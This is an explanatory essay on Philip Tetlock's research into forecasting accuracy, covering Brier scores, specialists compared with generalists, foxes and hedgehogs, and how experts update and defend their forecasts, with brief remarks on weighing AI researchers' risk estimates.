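# Do specialists forecast better than generalists? Tetlock's research and the weight of AI researchers' risk estimates

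## How is a forecaster's accuracy measured?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent about forty years collecting predictions about politics and economics and checking them against events. He began in the mid-1980s because, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, respected, well-credentialed analysts flatly disagreed about how the Cold War was going, which made it hard to see what their expertise consisted of. Nobody kept a record that could settle the matter. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, said that liberals were sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. After Gorbachev rose to power and the Soviet Union fell, both camps explained away their mistakes.

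*Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (Tetlock 2005), which opens the book *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the same habits in the argument over Iraq. Supporters of the 2003 invasion had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When none appeared, some asked for patience, some thought the weapons had gone to Syria, and some argued that overestimating Saddam Hussein was a better mistake than underestimating him. Any of these might have been true. But each side was judging its own accuracy, so Tetlock put a large number of standardized questions to experts of every persuasion and scored all of them by the same rules.

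AI now presents a similar problem, because specialists in AI and its dangers estimate the risk of catastrophe very differently from generalists with strong forecasting records. Nobody can wait to see who was right, so the past accuracy of each kind of forecaster is some of the little evidence available.

### Who is forecasting

The word "expert" covers several groups, and a good deal of confusion about Tetlock's work comes from treating them as one group. A *specialist*, or "domain expert" in some studies, is a person forecasting inside the field of their training and profession, such as a scholar of Russia answering a question about the Kremlin. Tetlock uses *dilettante* for a trained professional who forecasts outside their own field, such as the same scholar answering a question about a Canadian election. A *generalist* is a well-informed forecaster without professional training in the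 field of the question.

Forecasters qualify as *superforecasters* by accuracy alone. The term originally referred to the most accurate 2% each year in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led. The project was a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Bill Flack, one of the original superforecasters, was a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska with no history of writing about world politics.

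So "experts did no better" could mean that specialists tied with dilettantes, or that professionals of all kinds tied with the public. The term "AI expert" is also ambiguous. Newspapers call both an engineer who has built AI systems for fifteen years and a researcher who has spent as long studying how they might cause harm AI experts, but there is no obvious reason why the two should be good at forecasting the same things.

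### Turning an opinion into a score

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) compared Flack with Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist. Flack had given probabilities for hundreds of questions over four years, and neutral umpires had scored his forecasts. Friedman is far better known, but the many warnings in his columns are about what "could" or "might" happen. People who see those words in isolation read them as anything from about 10% to about 85%, so no outcome can count for or against such a forecast.

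A scorable question has to pass what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer it yes or no without asking what it meant. "Will North Korea detonate a nuclear device before the end of this year?" passes, or nearly passes, while "Will North Korea become more aggressive?" fails because "more aggressive" is too vague. The forecaster then gives a probability that the answer is yes.

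Forecasts can be scored without settling whether a one-off event like a coup has a probability. The scorer counts how many of the events that a person rated at 30% took place. This takes many questions, because a single event can happen without refuting a 30% forecast. Many people doubt that one-off events have probabilities. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and give the usual reply that every event is unique in some way and everything depends on the class of events one puts it in.

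Two qualities matter in such a record, and a forecaster can have either without the other. *Calibration* is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If only 70% of the events she calls 90% likely happen, she is overconfident. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

The usual measure that combines the two is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau and elsewhere from playing the system, that is, from announcing whatever would score well when they thought something else. His score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

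Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the ones here.)

A forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better. Her announcement affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. If she thinks 70% and says 100%, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

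How heavily to penalize a confident error is a matter of choice. Some other scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns a 100% probability to an event that doesn't happen, which Tetlock compares to reputational death. Under Brier's rule, she scores 1 on that question and can slowly recover on later ones.

### Taking the score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives them in a convenient form. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated, so that all the 10% forecasts go together, all the 20% forecasts, and so on. Then:

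Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate variance

- Calibration error: for each group, the squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened, averaged over all forecasts.
- Resolution: for each group, the squared gap between how often its events happened and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. This is the term that measures discrimination.
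- Base-rate variance: *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions alone, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

Two forecasters each predict the same ten events, three of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance to each of the three that happen and 10% to each of the seven that do not.

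Forecaster A has only one group because he always said 30%. Of the events, 30% happened, so his calibration error is zero. That is also the base rate, so his resolution is zero too. His score is therefore the base-rate variance, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

B's forecasts fall into two groups. Everything she called 60% happened and nothing she called 10% did, so her calibration error is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.048 + 0.007 = 0.055. Her resolution is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21, the highest possible on these questions.

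| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.055 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Base-rate variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.055 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are of no use to anyone who wants to know which three events to prepare for. B distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't without a mistake, and her whole score comes from giving probabilities that were too cautious.

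Her fault is also the easier one to repair. Calibration can in principle be fixed afterwards by statistics and resolution cannot, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out. Someone who knew B's habits could read her 60% as 100% and her 10% as 0%, and her score would drop to zero. No such translation helps A, whose forecasts are all the same number. (With ten events this is hindsight, of course. It would take a much longer record to justify reading anybody's 60% as a certainty.)

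A high resolution score does not by itself show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely to happen. Suppose Forecaster C says 10% for the three events that happen and 60% for the seven that do not. C's forecasts separate the two groups as completely as B's do, so C's resolution is also 0.21. Only the calibration error, 0.495, reflects the fact that C gave the higher probability to the events that did not happen. C's Brier score is also 0.495.

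Splitting the Brier score into measures such as calibration and discrimination works less well for political forecasts than for rain forecasts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, worked on the IARPA tournament, where the questions ranged from elections to disease counts to stock prices. Unlike the base rate of rainy days, the rate at which the first listed answer is correct across such a mixture isn't meaningful. Changing which answer is listed first alters the calibration and discrimination figures, even though the forecasts and the overall Brier score stay the same.

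Rounding also introduces error, because the three terms add up exactly only if each group holds a single stated probability. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe grouped sea temperature forecasts into a few broad bins and got a sum up to 25% higher than the true score. For these reasons, small differences between two forecasters in calibration alone or discrimination alone deserve some suspicion.

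### Good compared with what?

A Brier score means little until it is compared with what another person, or a simple rule, would have scored on the same questions. A score of 0.055 is excellent on the ten events above. But if the questions are about events that happen one time in twenty, a person who knows only that rate and says 5% every time will beat it with a score of 0.0475.

The lowest standard is chance, which means giving every answer the same probability. Popular accounts call this the "dart-throwing chimp". On a yes-or-no question, a chance forecast is 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. Most of Tetlock's early questions had three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, so a chance forecast gives each a probability of one third.

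How hard it is to beat chance depends on who wrote the questions. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that the study had deliberately left out questions that experts would find dumb, which are the ones they agree on and would get right. Collins, reporting Caplan's argument in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the answer options also help random guessing because they leave out absurd outcomes, such as growth of a million per cent. This argument seems right, and it limits what we can conclude when experts score about the same as chance. It has much less force against comparisons between two groups of people who answered the same questions.

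A base-rate forecaster, like A, knows only how often such things happen. A was a little lucky that 30% matched the actual frequency, which no one knows in advance. Brier's illustration also had three rainy days in ten, and he noted that a forecaster who used an older climate figure of 20% would have scored slightly worse (0.22 against 0.21 on the scale used here).

Forecasters can also be compared with two simple rules based on current conditions. One predicts no change, for example that the government in office will stay in office. The other predicts that the recent trend will continue. These rules are often harder to beat than the base rate, partly because people expect more change in the short term than they get, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton. Siegert uses forecasts of European summer temperatures to show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The forecasting system scored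 0.138 on a measure related to the Brier score, where lower is again better. Always predicting from the long-run record scored 0.22, and a rule that relied on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. The system's advantage over the second rule was about half its advantage over the first.

The last standard is how well other people forecast. In the late 1980s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Tetlock that the average political expert would struggle to forecast better than an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock says political scientists have been struggling with that benchmark ever since. He also compared his experts with Berkeley undergraduates, and specialists with dilettantes. The same performance can look poor or impressive depending on the comparison. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, uses an index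 on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9, which is far from perfect but clearly better than the 62.8 he gives for ordinary people.

All of these comparisons have a deadline, and a forecast that comes true after it counts as wrong. One of Tetlock's experts, who thought that ethnic nationalism would tear states apart, forecast in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, and saw Crimea as a particular Russian obsession. He got a terrible score, but in 2014 Russia took Crimea. Tetlock calls this a complication that "we can't sweep under the rug", though almost any forecaster who fails can claim to have been right but early.

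### Why averages do well

Suppose that two people forecast an event that goes on to happen. One says 40% and scores 0.36; the other says 80% and scores 0.04. Their scores average 0.20. But the average of their *forecasts* is 60%, and that scores 0.16. This is no accident of the numbers. For squared errors it is always true that:

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

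A variance cannot be negative, so the averaged forecast is never less accurate than its members are on average, and the gain grows as they disagree more. One person's overestimate cancels part of another's underestimate. The best member can still beat the average, as the person who said 80% did here, but people rarely know beforehand who that will be.

Tetlock's data illustrate how disagreement makes averaging forecasts more useful. He sorted his experts by thinking style into "foxes", who combine many partial ideas, and "hedgehogs", who apply one large theory. According to Collins, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs made more extreme mistakes in different directions, so averaging cancelled out more error. If they had all held the same theory, averaging would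 have helped little, because it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

A plain average of forecasts can be too close to 50%. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama's advisers put the probability that bin Laden was there between 35% and 95%, with a median of about 75%. Tetlock asks what Obama should have concluded if every adviser had said 75%. If they had all read the same files, he should have concluded 75%. If one had satellite pictures, another had intercepted messages and a third had spies on the ground, his estimate should have been higher, because each adviser had a separate reason to think bin Laden was there. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 75% from independent evidence, the combined probability is 90%. Mellers, the statistician Lyle Ungar and others on the Good Judgment team developed algorithms that make this kind of adjustment,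 called extremizing, by pushing an average towards 0 or 100%. How far to push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and estimating that takes a long record of many people answering many questions.

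## What did Tetlock's twenty-year study find about specialists?

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including academics, journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Most had doctorates, and according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) they averaged more than twelve years of experience in their specialties. He collected their forecasts from the 1980s until 2003, published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, and updated the book for a second edition in 2017.

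The questions included whether Mikhail Gorbachev would fall in a coup and whether Quebec would leave Canada. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, so the same people were specialists on some questions and dilettantes on others. The two groups therefore can't have differed much in intelligence, education or patience, and any gap between their scores should mostly reflect their knowledge of the subject.

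Most of the questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues on the same project. Most questions had three possible answers. For these, the expert rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 8, 1 and 1 meant probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%.

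Accounts of the study give very different figures for its size. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports 82,361 probability estimates. In *About this Issue*, a 2011 Cato Unbound essay, the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock report about 28,000 predictions, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts every probability, while the smaller ones count every question an expert answered. A forecast on a question with three possible answers contains three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450. If a few thousand of the questions had only two answers, the total would rise to 28,000 or 29,000. On this interpretation, each expert answered about a hundred questions on average.

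### Overconfidence and the comparison with chance

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was overconfidence. When his experts were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Collins reports one likely reason. When Tetlock broke the forecasts into their parts, he found that the experts had nearly always worked out the odds as if their understanding of the situation were correct. Suppose a forecaster has a theory of Soviet politics that implies a 90% chance that the Communist Party will keep power, and would say 30% if she gave up the theory. If she is two-thirds sure of the theory, she should forecast 70%, because a forecast of 90% ignores the chance that the theory is wrong.

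Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Experts with such poor scores may still know a good deal, because overconfidence can hide their knowledge. Suppose an expert answering questions with three possible answers always gives her favourite an 80% chance and the others 10% each, and her favourite comes true half the time. She clearly knows something, since guessing would be right a third of the time. But her Brier score, averaged over the three answers, is 0.253, which is worse than the 0.222 that anyone can get by giving every answer a third. If she had given the same favourites 60% and the other answers 20% each, she would have scored 0.213 and beaten chance.

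The most quoted verdict on the study is harsher than Gardner and Tetlock's. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review of the book, Louis Menand concluded that people who spend their lives studying the state of the world forecast worse than dart-throwing monkeys. *The Limits of Expertise* reprints the passage, which is about only calibration, one of Tetlock's two scales. Nobody can beat the monkey on that scale. Exactly one of the three answers to each question comes true, so a monkey that gives every answer a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, though it has no discrimination because it always gives the same number. Anyone who gives unequal probabilities risks doing worse than the monkey on calibration in the hope of gaining more on discrimination. The experts gained slightly more on discrimination than they lost on calibration.

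### Simple rules and statistical models

Tetlock also compared the experts with formulas. Gardner and Tetlock say that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* says that the experts beat or tied some of the formulas. Both can be true, because Tetlock tried several. Nobody disputes that the more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Collins identifies these as generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity, such as economic growth, from its own recent values and those of related quantities.

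The comparison is a little unfair to the experts. As Collins points out, they were filling in a survey and probably gave many of their answers off the top of their heads. They had no money or public reputation at stake. A statistician who fits a model to years of data has put in more work. But Collins also notes that this doesn't explain why the experts did so poorly in their own fields, where they might already have had a suitable model in mind.

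Much of the experts' error came from predicting too much change. LeCompte reports that they gave too little probability to the status quo and too much to rare events. Many, for instance, thought Quebec would secede. In the book, Tetlock attributes this to people's habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how good a story they can tell about it. An observer who can describe in detail how a government might collapse will give that outcome a high probability, even if such governments almost always survive. He argues that when we know little besides how often each outcome happens, we should predict the most common one.

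### Specialists against dilettantes

Simple rules are hard for anyone to beat, so comparing specialists with dilettantes is a better test of the value of specialist knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues write that experts inside their own domains "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields". Collins says that neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own field made much difference to accuracy, and that expertise raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

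LeCompte adds that both groups expected too much change, but the specialists expected more of it than the dilettantes did and overestimated the likelihood of rare events more. When Tetlock asked people to imagine in detail how an event might come about, the event seemed more likely to everyone, and the effect was larger for specialists. This fits Tetlock's idea about stories, since a person who knows a country's generals, factions and debts has more material for a story about its collapse than an outsider.

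If this is right, specialists could know more than dilettantes and still score no better. Suppose that governments of a certain kind stay in office after 80% of elections, but only 70% when a ruling party is split. A specialist notices such a split and gives the government a 40% chance. She is right that it is in more danger than usual, but she lowers her estimate much too far, and her expected Brier score is 0.30. A dilettante who has never heard of the split and says 80% can expect 0.22. Moving away from the base rate improves the expected score only if the true frequency for cases like this one is closer to the new figure than to the base rate.

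The example shows that specialists could have had real knowledge and still produced this result, but not that they did. The additional facts they knew may instead have had little bearing on what happened next, in which case no amount of caution would have given them a lead. Both explanations may be right, for different questions. Specialists can learn to make smaller adjustments, but this would give them a lead only on questions where their additional facts help predict the outcome.

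People often defend or attack specialists with single cases, which are a poor guide. Someone who summarized Tetlock's January 2007 talk asked him which experts had been most right about Iraq. He named the regional experts, who had opposed the invasion, and added that they were then predicting the partition of Iraq into Kurdish, Shia and Sunni areas, which has not happened. Anyone could use the first forecast to argue that regional specialists forecast better than others, or the second to argue that they expect too much upheaval.

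### How quickly more knowledge stops helping

Tetlock concluded from results like these, in a passage Menand quotes, that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly". The first things a person learns about a country, such as who governs it, how long its governments tend to last and whether it has been at war, improve her forecasts a lot, but the next ten years of study improve them very little. Tetlock saw no reason to suppose that political scientists who publish in the top journals were any better at reading emerging situations than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

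Specialists and dilettantes scored about the same, which is the evidence for the flat part of this curve. The evidence for the steep part comes from psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, whom Tetlock also asked to forecast after giving them short briefings. They did far worse than the experts, and worse than chance. The dilettantes, who knew a little about many countries, therefore forecast much better than people who had just read a briefing on one.

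A forecaster who knew nothing, and was aware of it, would give each answer a third and tie with the monkey. To do worse, a forecaster has to be confident without good reason. If a student gives eight points to a favourite that comes true only a third of the time, her Brier score is 0.331, which is worse than the monkey's 0.222. So the undergraduates did worse than chance partly because they knew too little and partly because they didn't allow for it. The professionals may have been ahead because they knew more about politics or because they had more practice at hedging, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

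A psychology student with a briefing also differs greatly from a foreign-policy professional working outside her region, who is older, has usually finished a doctorate and follows the news as part of her job. The returns to knowledge level off somewhere between the two, but the study can't show where because it had no group of ordinary, attentive newspaper readers. The dilettantes stood in for such readers, though they were probably better informed than most of them. It is fair to infer that a person doesn't need a career in Soviet studies to forecast Soviet politics about as well as those who have one, but harder to say how much less than the dilettantes a person could know and still do as well.

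### Fame

Experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock's main explanation, which he gave to Knowledge at Wharton, is that producers choose guests who make good television. One expert might predict with great confidence that fundamentalists will stage a coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years, and tell a good story about why. Another might say that Saudi Arabia has some sources of instability but also some powerful forces that hold it together, so the best bet is no major change. Producers would prefer the first expert, but the second will usually be right because most countries don't have a coup in any given couple of years.

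It could also be that fame makes people overconfident, or that famous experts exaggerate on purpose. Some of those who scored badly said something like the latter, that they were trying to win over reporters who wanted a sound bite and had never aimed for accuracy. LeCompte reports that Tetlock checked this and found no relation between having such a motive and being inaccurate, which counts against the idea that the bad forecasts were deliberate. We can't tell from a correlation which of the other two explanations is right, and both may be partly true.

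Either way, the experts on television are not a representative sample of experts. A viewer who loses faith in specialists after watching pundits get an election wrong has mostly been watching the overconfident ones.

### Were the questions too hard?

Although Caplan objected that the study left out the questions on which experts agree, he accepted in his Econlib post that experts are overconfident about controversial matters. He thought this finding was important and that experts should stop being overconfident. But he saw no reason in it to doubt what economists agree on about free trade, and he worried that cranks would use the book to demand equal time for protectionism and intelligent design.

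A reader of Caplan's post compared the questions to bets on American football. When the champions play a weak team, bookmakers ask whether the champions will win by more than a certain number of points, and they set that number so that the answer is hard to guess. A gambler who does no better than chance on such bets may still know which team is stronger.

Caplan developed the argument in a 2007 review essay for *Critical Review*, which he summarizes in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. He says there that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimps. He also objects that the dilettantes with whom Tetlock compared his specialists were experts themselves. Tetlock made only one major comparison with laypeople, the Berkeley undergraduates, and they lost badly. Caplan thought the book should have repeated this result far more often, because a casual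 reader could easily conclude that political experts are no better than astrologers.

The second complaint is right about what the book can support. The specialists and the dilettantes who tied with them were all highly educated professionals, so the tie gives no reason to think that the general public would have done as well. The first complaint is harder to assess, because nobody gave the experts the easy questions. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Caplan's post that it was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

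Easy questions would certainly have widened the experts' lead over chance, but they might have done little to help specialists beat dilettantes. Tetlock and colleagues remark that nobody needed to be a geopolitical genius to see that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland. A specialist in nuclear proliferation would get that right, but so would an economist who reads the newspaper. To favor specialists, a question would have to be easy for people in the field and hard for well-informed people outside it. Such questions exist in medicine and engineering, but Caplan and Tetlock would need to find out how many there are in politics.

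Tetlock replied to the book's critics in 2010 with *Second Thoughts about Expert Political Judgment*, the closing article of a symposium in *Critical Review*. In a later paper, Tetlock, Karvetski and others argue that a fair test of long-range forecasting needs questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. Asking who will be president of the United States in 25 years guarantees that everyone fails, and a question about Iceland's nuclear weapons makes it too easy to look skilled. This brings them closer to Caplan's position, since they accept that whoever picks the questions can decide in advance how good experts will look.

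### What Tetlock says the study did not show

Caplan's worry about misuse turned out to be reasonable. Before the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, most experts opposed leaving. Michael Gove, a leading Leave campaigner, said that Britain had had enough of experts, and according to Tetlock he cited *Expert Political Judgment* in support. But the experts were mostly predicting the consequences of a decision, and Gove was inviting voters to ignore them. The book has no evidence that voters forecast better than experts, and its evidence on laypeople suggests that they forecast worse.

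Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The study found that specialists had trouble beating outsiders, and that experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It did not show that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimps.

They also reject a conclusion that came from a much friendlier reader. Daniel Kahneman, in his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, wrote that the book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be more or less impossible. Accuracy did fall as the questions looked further ahead, for specialists and dilettantes alike. How fast it fell varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. But the main results stop at five years, so they could not show that forecasting beyond that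 is futile. (Tetlock had also asked a few questions about events up to 25 years away, which he could not finish scoring until 2022.)

The finding about specialists is narrower than either of these readings and has held up better. On contested political and economic questions one to five years ahead, professionals from other fields forecast about as well as specialists. Someone who wanted to know how likely Gorbachev was to fall from power therefore had little reason to prefer a Sovietologist to a well-informed specialist on Latin America. They had good reason to prefer either expert to a student with a briefing, and to prefer a good statistical model to all three on the subjects it covered.

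Specialists might still be needed for work other than forecasting. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. The study measured none of these skills. It gave participants the questions and the possible answers, and writing those takes someone who knows the subject well. The outsiders also relied on specialists for information. A Latin Americanist had learned most of what she knew about the Kremlin from people who studied it or reported on it for a living, and would have known less without them.

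These results are averages, and individual experts differed a great deal. According to LeCompte, those who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones and on questions outside their fields. Luck would not carry over like this, so some experts must have been better forecasters than others. Neither politics nor optimism or pessimism explained the difference, and conservatives did no better or worse than liberals. The one consistent pattern Tetlock found was in how the experts thought, particularly whether they relied on a single big idea or on many small ones.

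## Which styles of thinking forecast better?

Tetlock took the terms "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that the fox knows many small things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog might believe that nationalism decides the fate of states, and try to explain as much as possible with that idea. A fox picks different theories for different cases and tends to doubt the conclusions.

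Tetlock also tested other differences between experts, such as whether they had access to classified information or worked in universities. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that summarizes this part of the book, neither predicted accuracy, though moderates did somewhat better than extremists.

### Measuring thinking style

Tetlock's scale comes from a questionnaire of 13 statements, reprinted in *Quiz*, an earlier post on the same blog. For one item, experts read a description of Berlin's two types and say which end of the scale they belong to. Foxes also tend to agree that they are eager to hear other opinions even after making up their minds, that both sides in most conflicts could be right, and that politics is more like a cloud than a clock. Hedgehogs tend to agree that they dislike questions with many possible answers, that simple explanations of politics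 are within reach, and that people give up good ideas too early more often than they cling to bad ones.

Tetlock weighted the statements by factor analysis, which measures how strongly the answers to each one correlate with the answers to the rest. In *Quiz*, which rescales his weights, the expert's own choice between fox and hedgehog counts for 7 points and the statement with the lowest weight for 1. Scores range from −54 for a complete hedgehog to 54 for a complete fox.

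Tetlock also coded the experts' explanations for how much they weighed conflicting ideas and tried to reconcile them. Foxes put more effort into this than hedgehogs, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the experts' opinions of themselves.

### The size of the gap

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports the results on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better:

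| | Score |
|---|---|
| Elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of trends | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of trends | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Chance | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

So the foxes beat chance and the hedgehogs did not, but even the foxes lost to rules that just extended recent trends.

The best foxes explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. This share is a forecaster's resolution divided by the base-rate variance. Forecaster B, who perfectly separated the events that happened from those that didn't, would get 100%, and Forecaster A, who always said 30%, would get zero. The fox and hedgehog figures compare the best of one group with the worst of the other, so the gap between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog must be smaller.

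Collins reports that foxes did better on discrimination as well as calibration, so hedging alone can't explain their advantage. Someone who thinks politics is largely unpredictable will stay away from 0 and 100%, which protects her calibration even if she has no insight, but doesn't improve her discrimination.

### Hedgehogs in their own fields

Tetlock also found that foxes were more accurate inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs were less accurate inside theirs. The worst forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range predictions about their own specialties.

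If knowledge of a field helped foxes and hurt hedgehogs, averaging the two groups together would show little effect, even though it affected nearly everyone's accuracy. The tie between specialists and dilettantes would therefore be a poor guide to how well any particular specialist forecasts. Years of studying the field would be a reason to trust a fox more and a hedgehog less. This could apply to AI risk researchers if some of them are hedgehogs.

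Tetlock's explanation is that more knowledge gives a committed theorist more arguments for what she already believes. Suppose a theory starts at even odds, each fact for it multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, and each fact against it divides them by 1.5. A hedgehog accepts the facts that support her theory and explains away the rest. If she knows two facts on each side outside her field and eight on each side within it, she should be at 50% in both cases, but she reaches 69% outside her field and 96% within it. If she uses these figures as forecasts, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.29 outside her field to 0.46 within it.

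Learning more improves the forecasts of a fox who counts the facts on both sides, unless the facts are evenly balanced, and even then it doesn't make her forecasts worse.

The results for extremists fit this explanation. Among hedgehogs, extremists did far worse than moderates, while among foxes it made little difference how extreme their politics were. But Tetlock couldn't assign people to be hedgehogs, so other explanations are possible. Experts usually have more of their reputation at stake in their own field, where they have published their views and argued with rivals. A hedgehog who has defended a theory in print for twenty years may stick to it out of pride, regardless of how much she knows.

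### How much did they change their minds?

Tetlock also tested whether experts learned from being wrong. Before an event, he asked them how likely an outcome was if their own understanding of the situation was right, how likely it was if a rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. After the event, he asked again how confident they were. By Bayes' rule, their first answers determine how much confidence they should have lost if the outcome surprised them.

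Suppose a forecaster is two-thirds sure of a theory of Soviet politics that implies a 90% chance that the Communist Party will keep power. Without the theory, she would say 30%. Then the Party loses power. This outcome had a 10% chance if her theory was right and a 70% chance if it was wrong, so it was seven times as likely if she was wrong. Bayes' rule divides her initial odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the theory by seven, which leaves 2 to 7. Her confidence in the theory should fall by about 44 points, to 22%.

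According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs moved about 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became *more* confident after being wrong. Here is what those percentages would mean for this forecaster, including her forecast for the next regime to which her theory applies, if the theory again implies 90% and the rival view 30%:

| | Confidence in the theory | Next forecast |
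|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 67% | 70% |
| After, moving as Bayes' rule requires | 22% | 43% |
| After, moving like a fox | 40% | 54% |
| After, moving like a hedgehog | 58% | 65% |

The hedgehog makes almost the same forecast as before. She could go through several more surprises of this kind before she stopped expecting such regimes to survive. The fox also updates too little, but two or three surprises would change her forecasts a lot.

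The test uses the experts' own probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on somebody else's theory of politics. Experts could still object that they chose the numbers carelessly. An expert who said 90% when her real view was closer to 75% would be right to update less than the formula requires, but that would mean her original forecast was overconfident.

Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, later claiming to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Someone who remembers a 10% forecast as 40% doesn't think she was very wrong, so she sees little to learn from. Foxes misremembered their forecasts less often than hedgehogs did.

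### "It almost happened"

Experts who were wrong defended themselves by saying that the event had almost happened, that they were wrong only about the timing, that they had been unlucky, or that they had made the right mistake because it was better to be safe than sorry. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, and that their supporters help them come up with such defenses.

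Any of these defenses can be true. In 1995, Quebec voted to stay in Canada by a margin of about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted secession could fairly say that it almost happened. But an expert who uses this defense should also accept it from her rivals when her own forecast comes true just as narrowly. Collins reports that experts almost never did this.

"Wrong only on timing" is a good defense if the original forecast left room for a later date. An expert who thinks a regime has a 20% chance of falling each year should give it a 67% chance of falling within five years. If it survives, she can keep most of her theory, because she gave that outcome a 33% chance. If she had instead said 95%, she would have given survival only a 5% chance, and should doubt her theory much more. A fair test of the defense is whether she will now state a new deadline and a new probability,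 and lose confidence if the regime survives that too.

The "right mistake" defense confuses a forecast with a decision. A government may be wise to prepare for weapons that have only a 20% chance of existing, because being caught unprepared would do so much harm. The forecaster should still put the probability at 20%.

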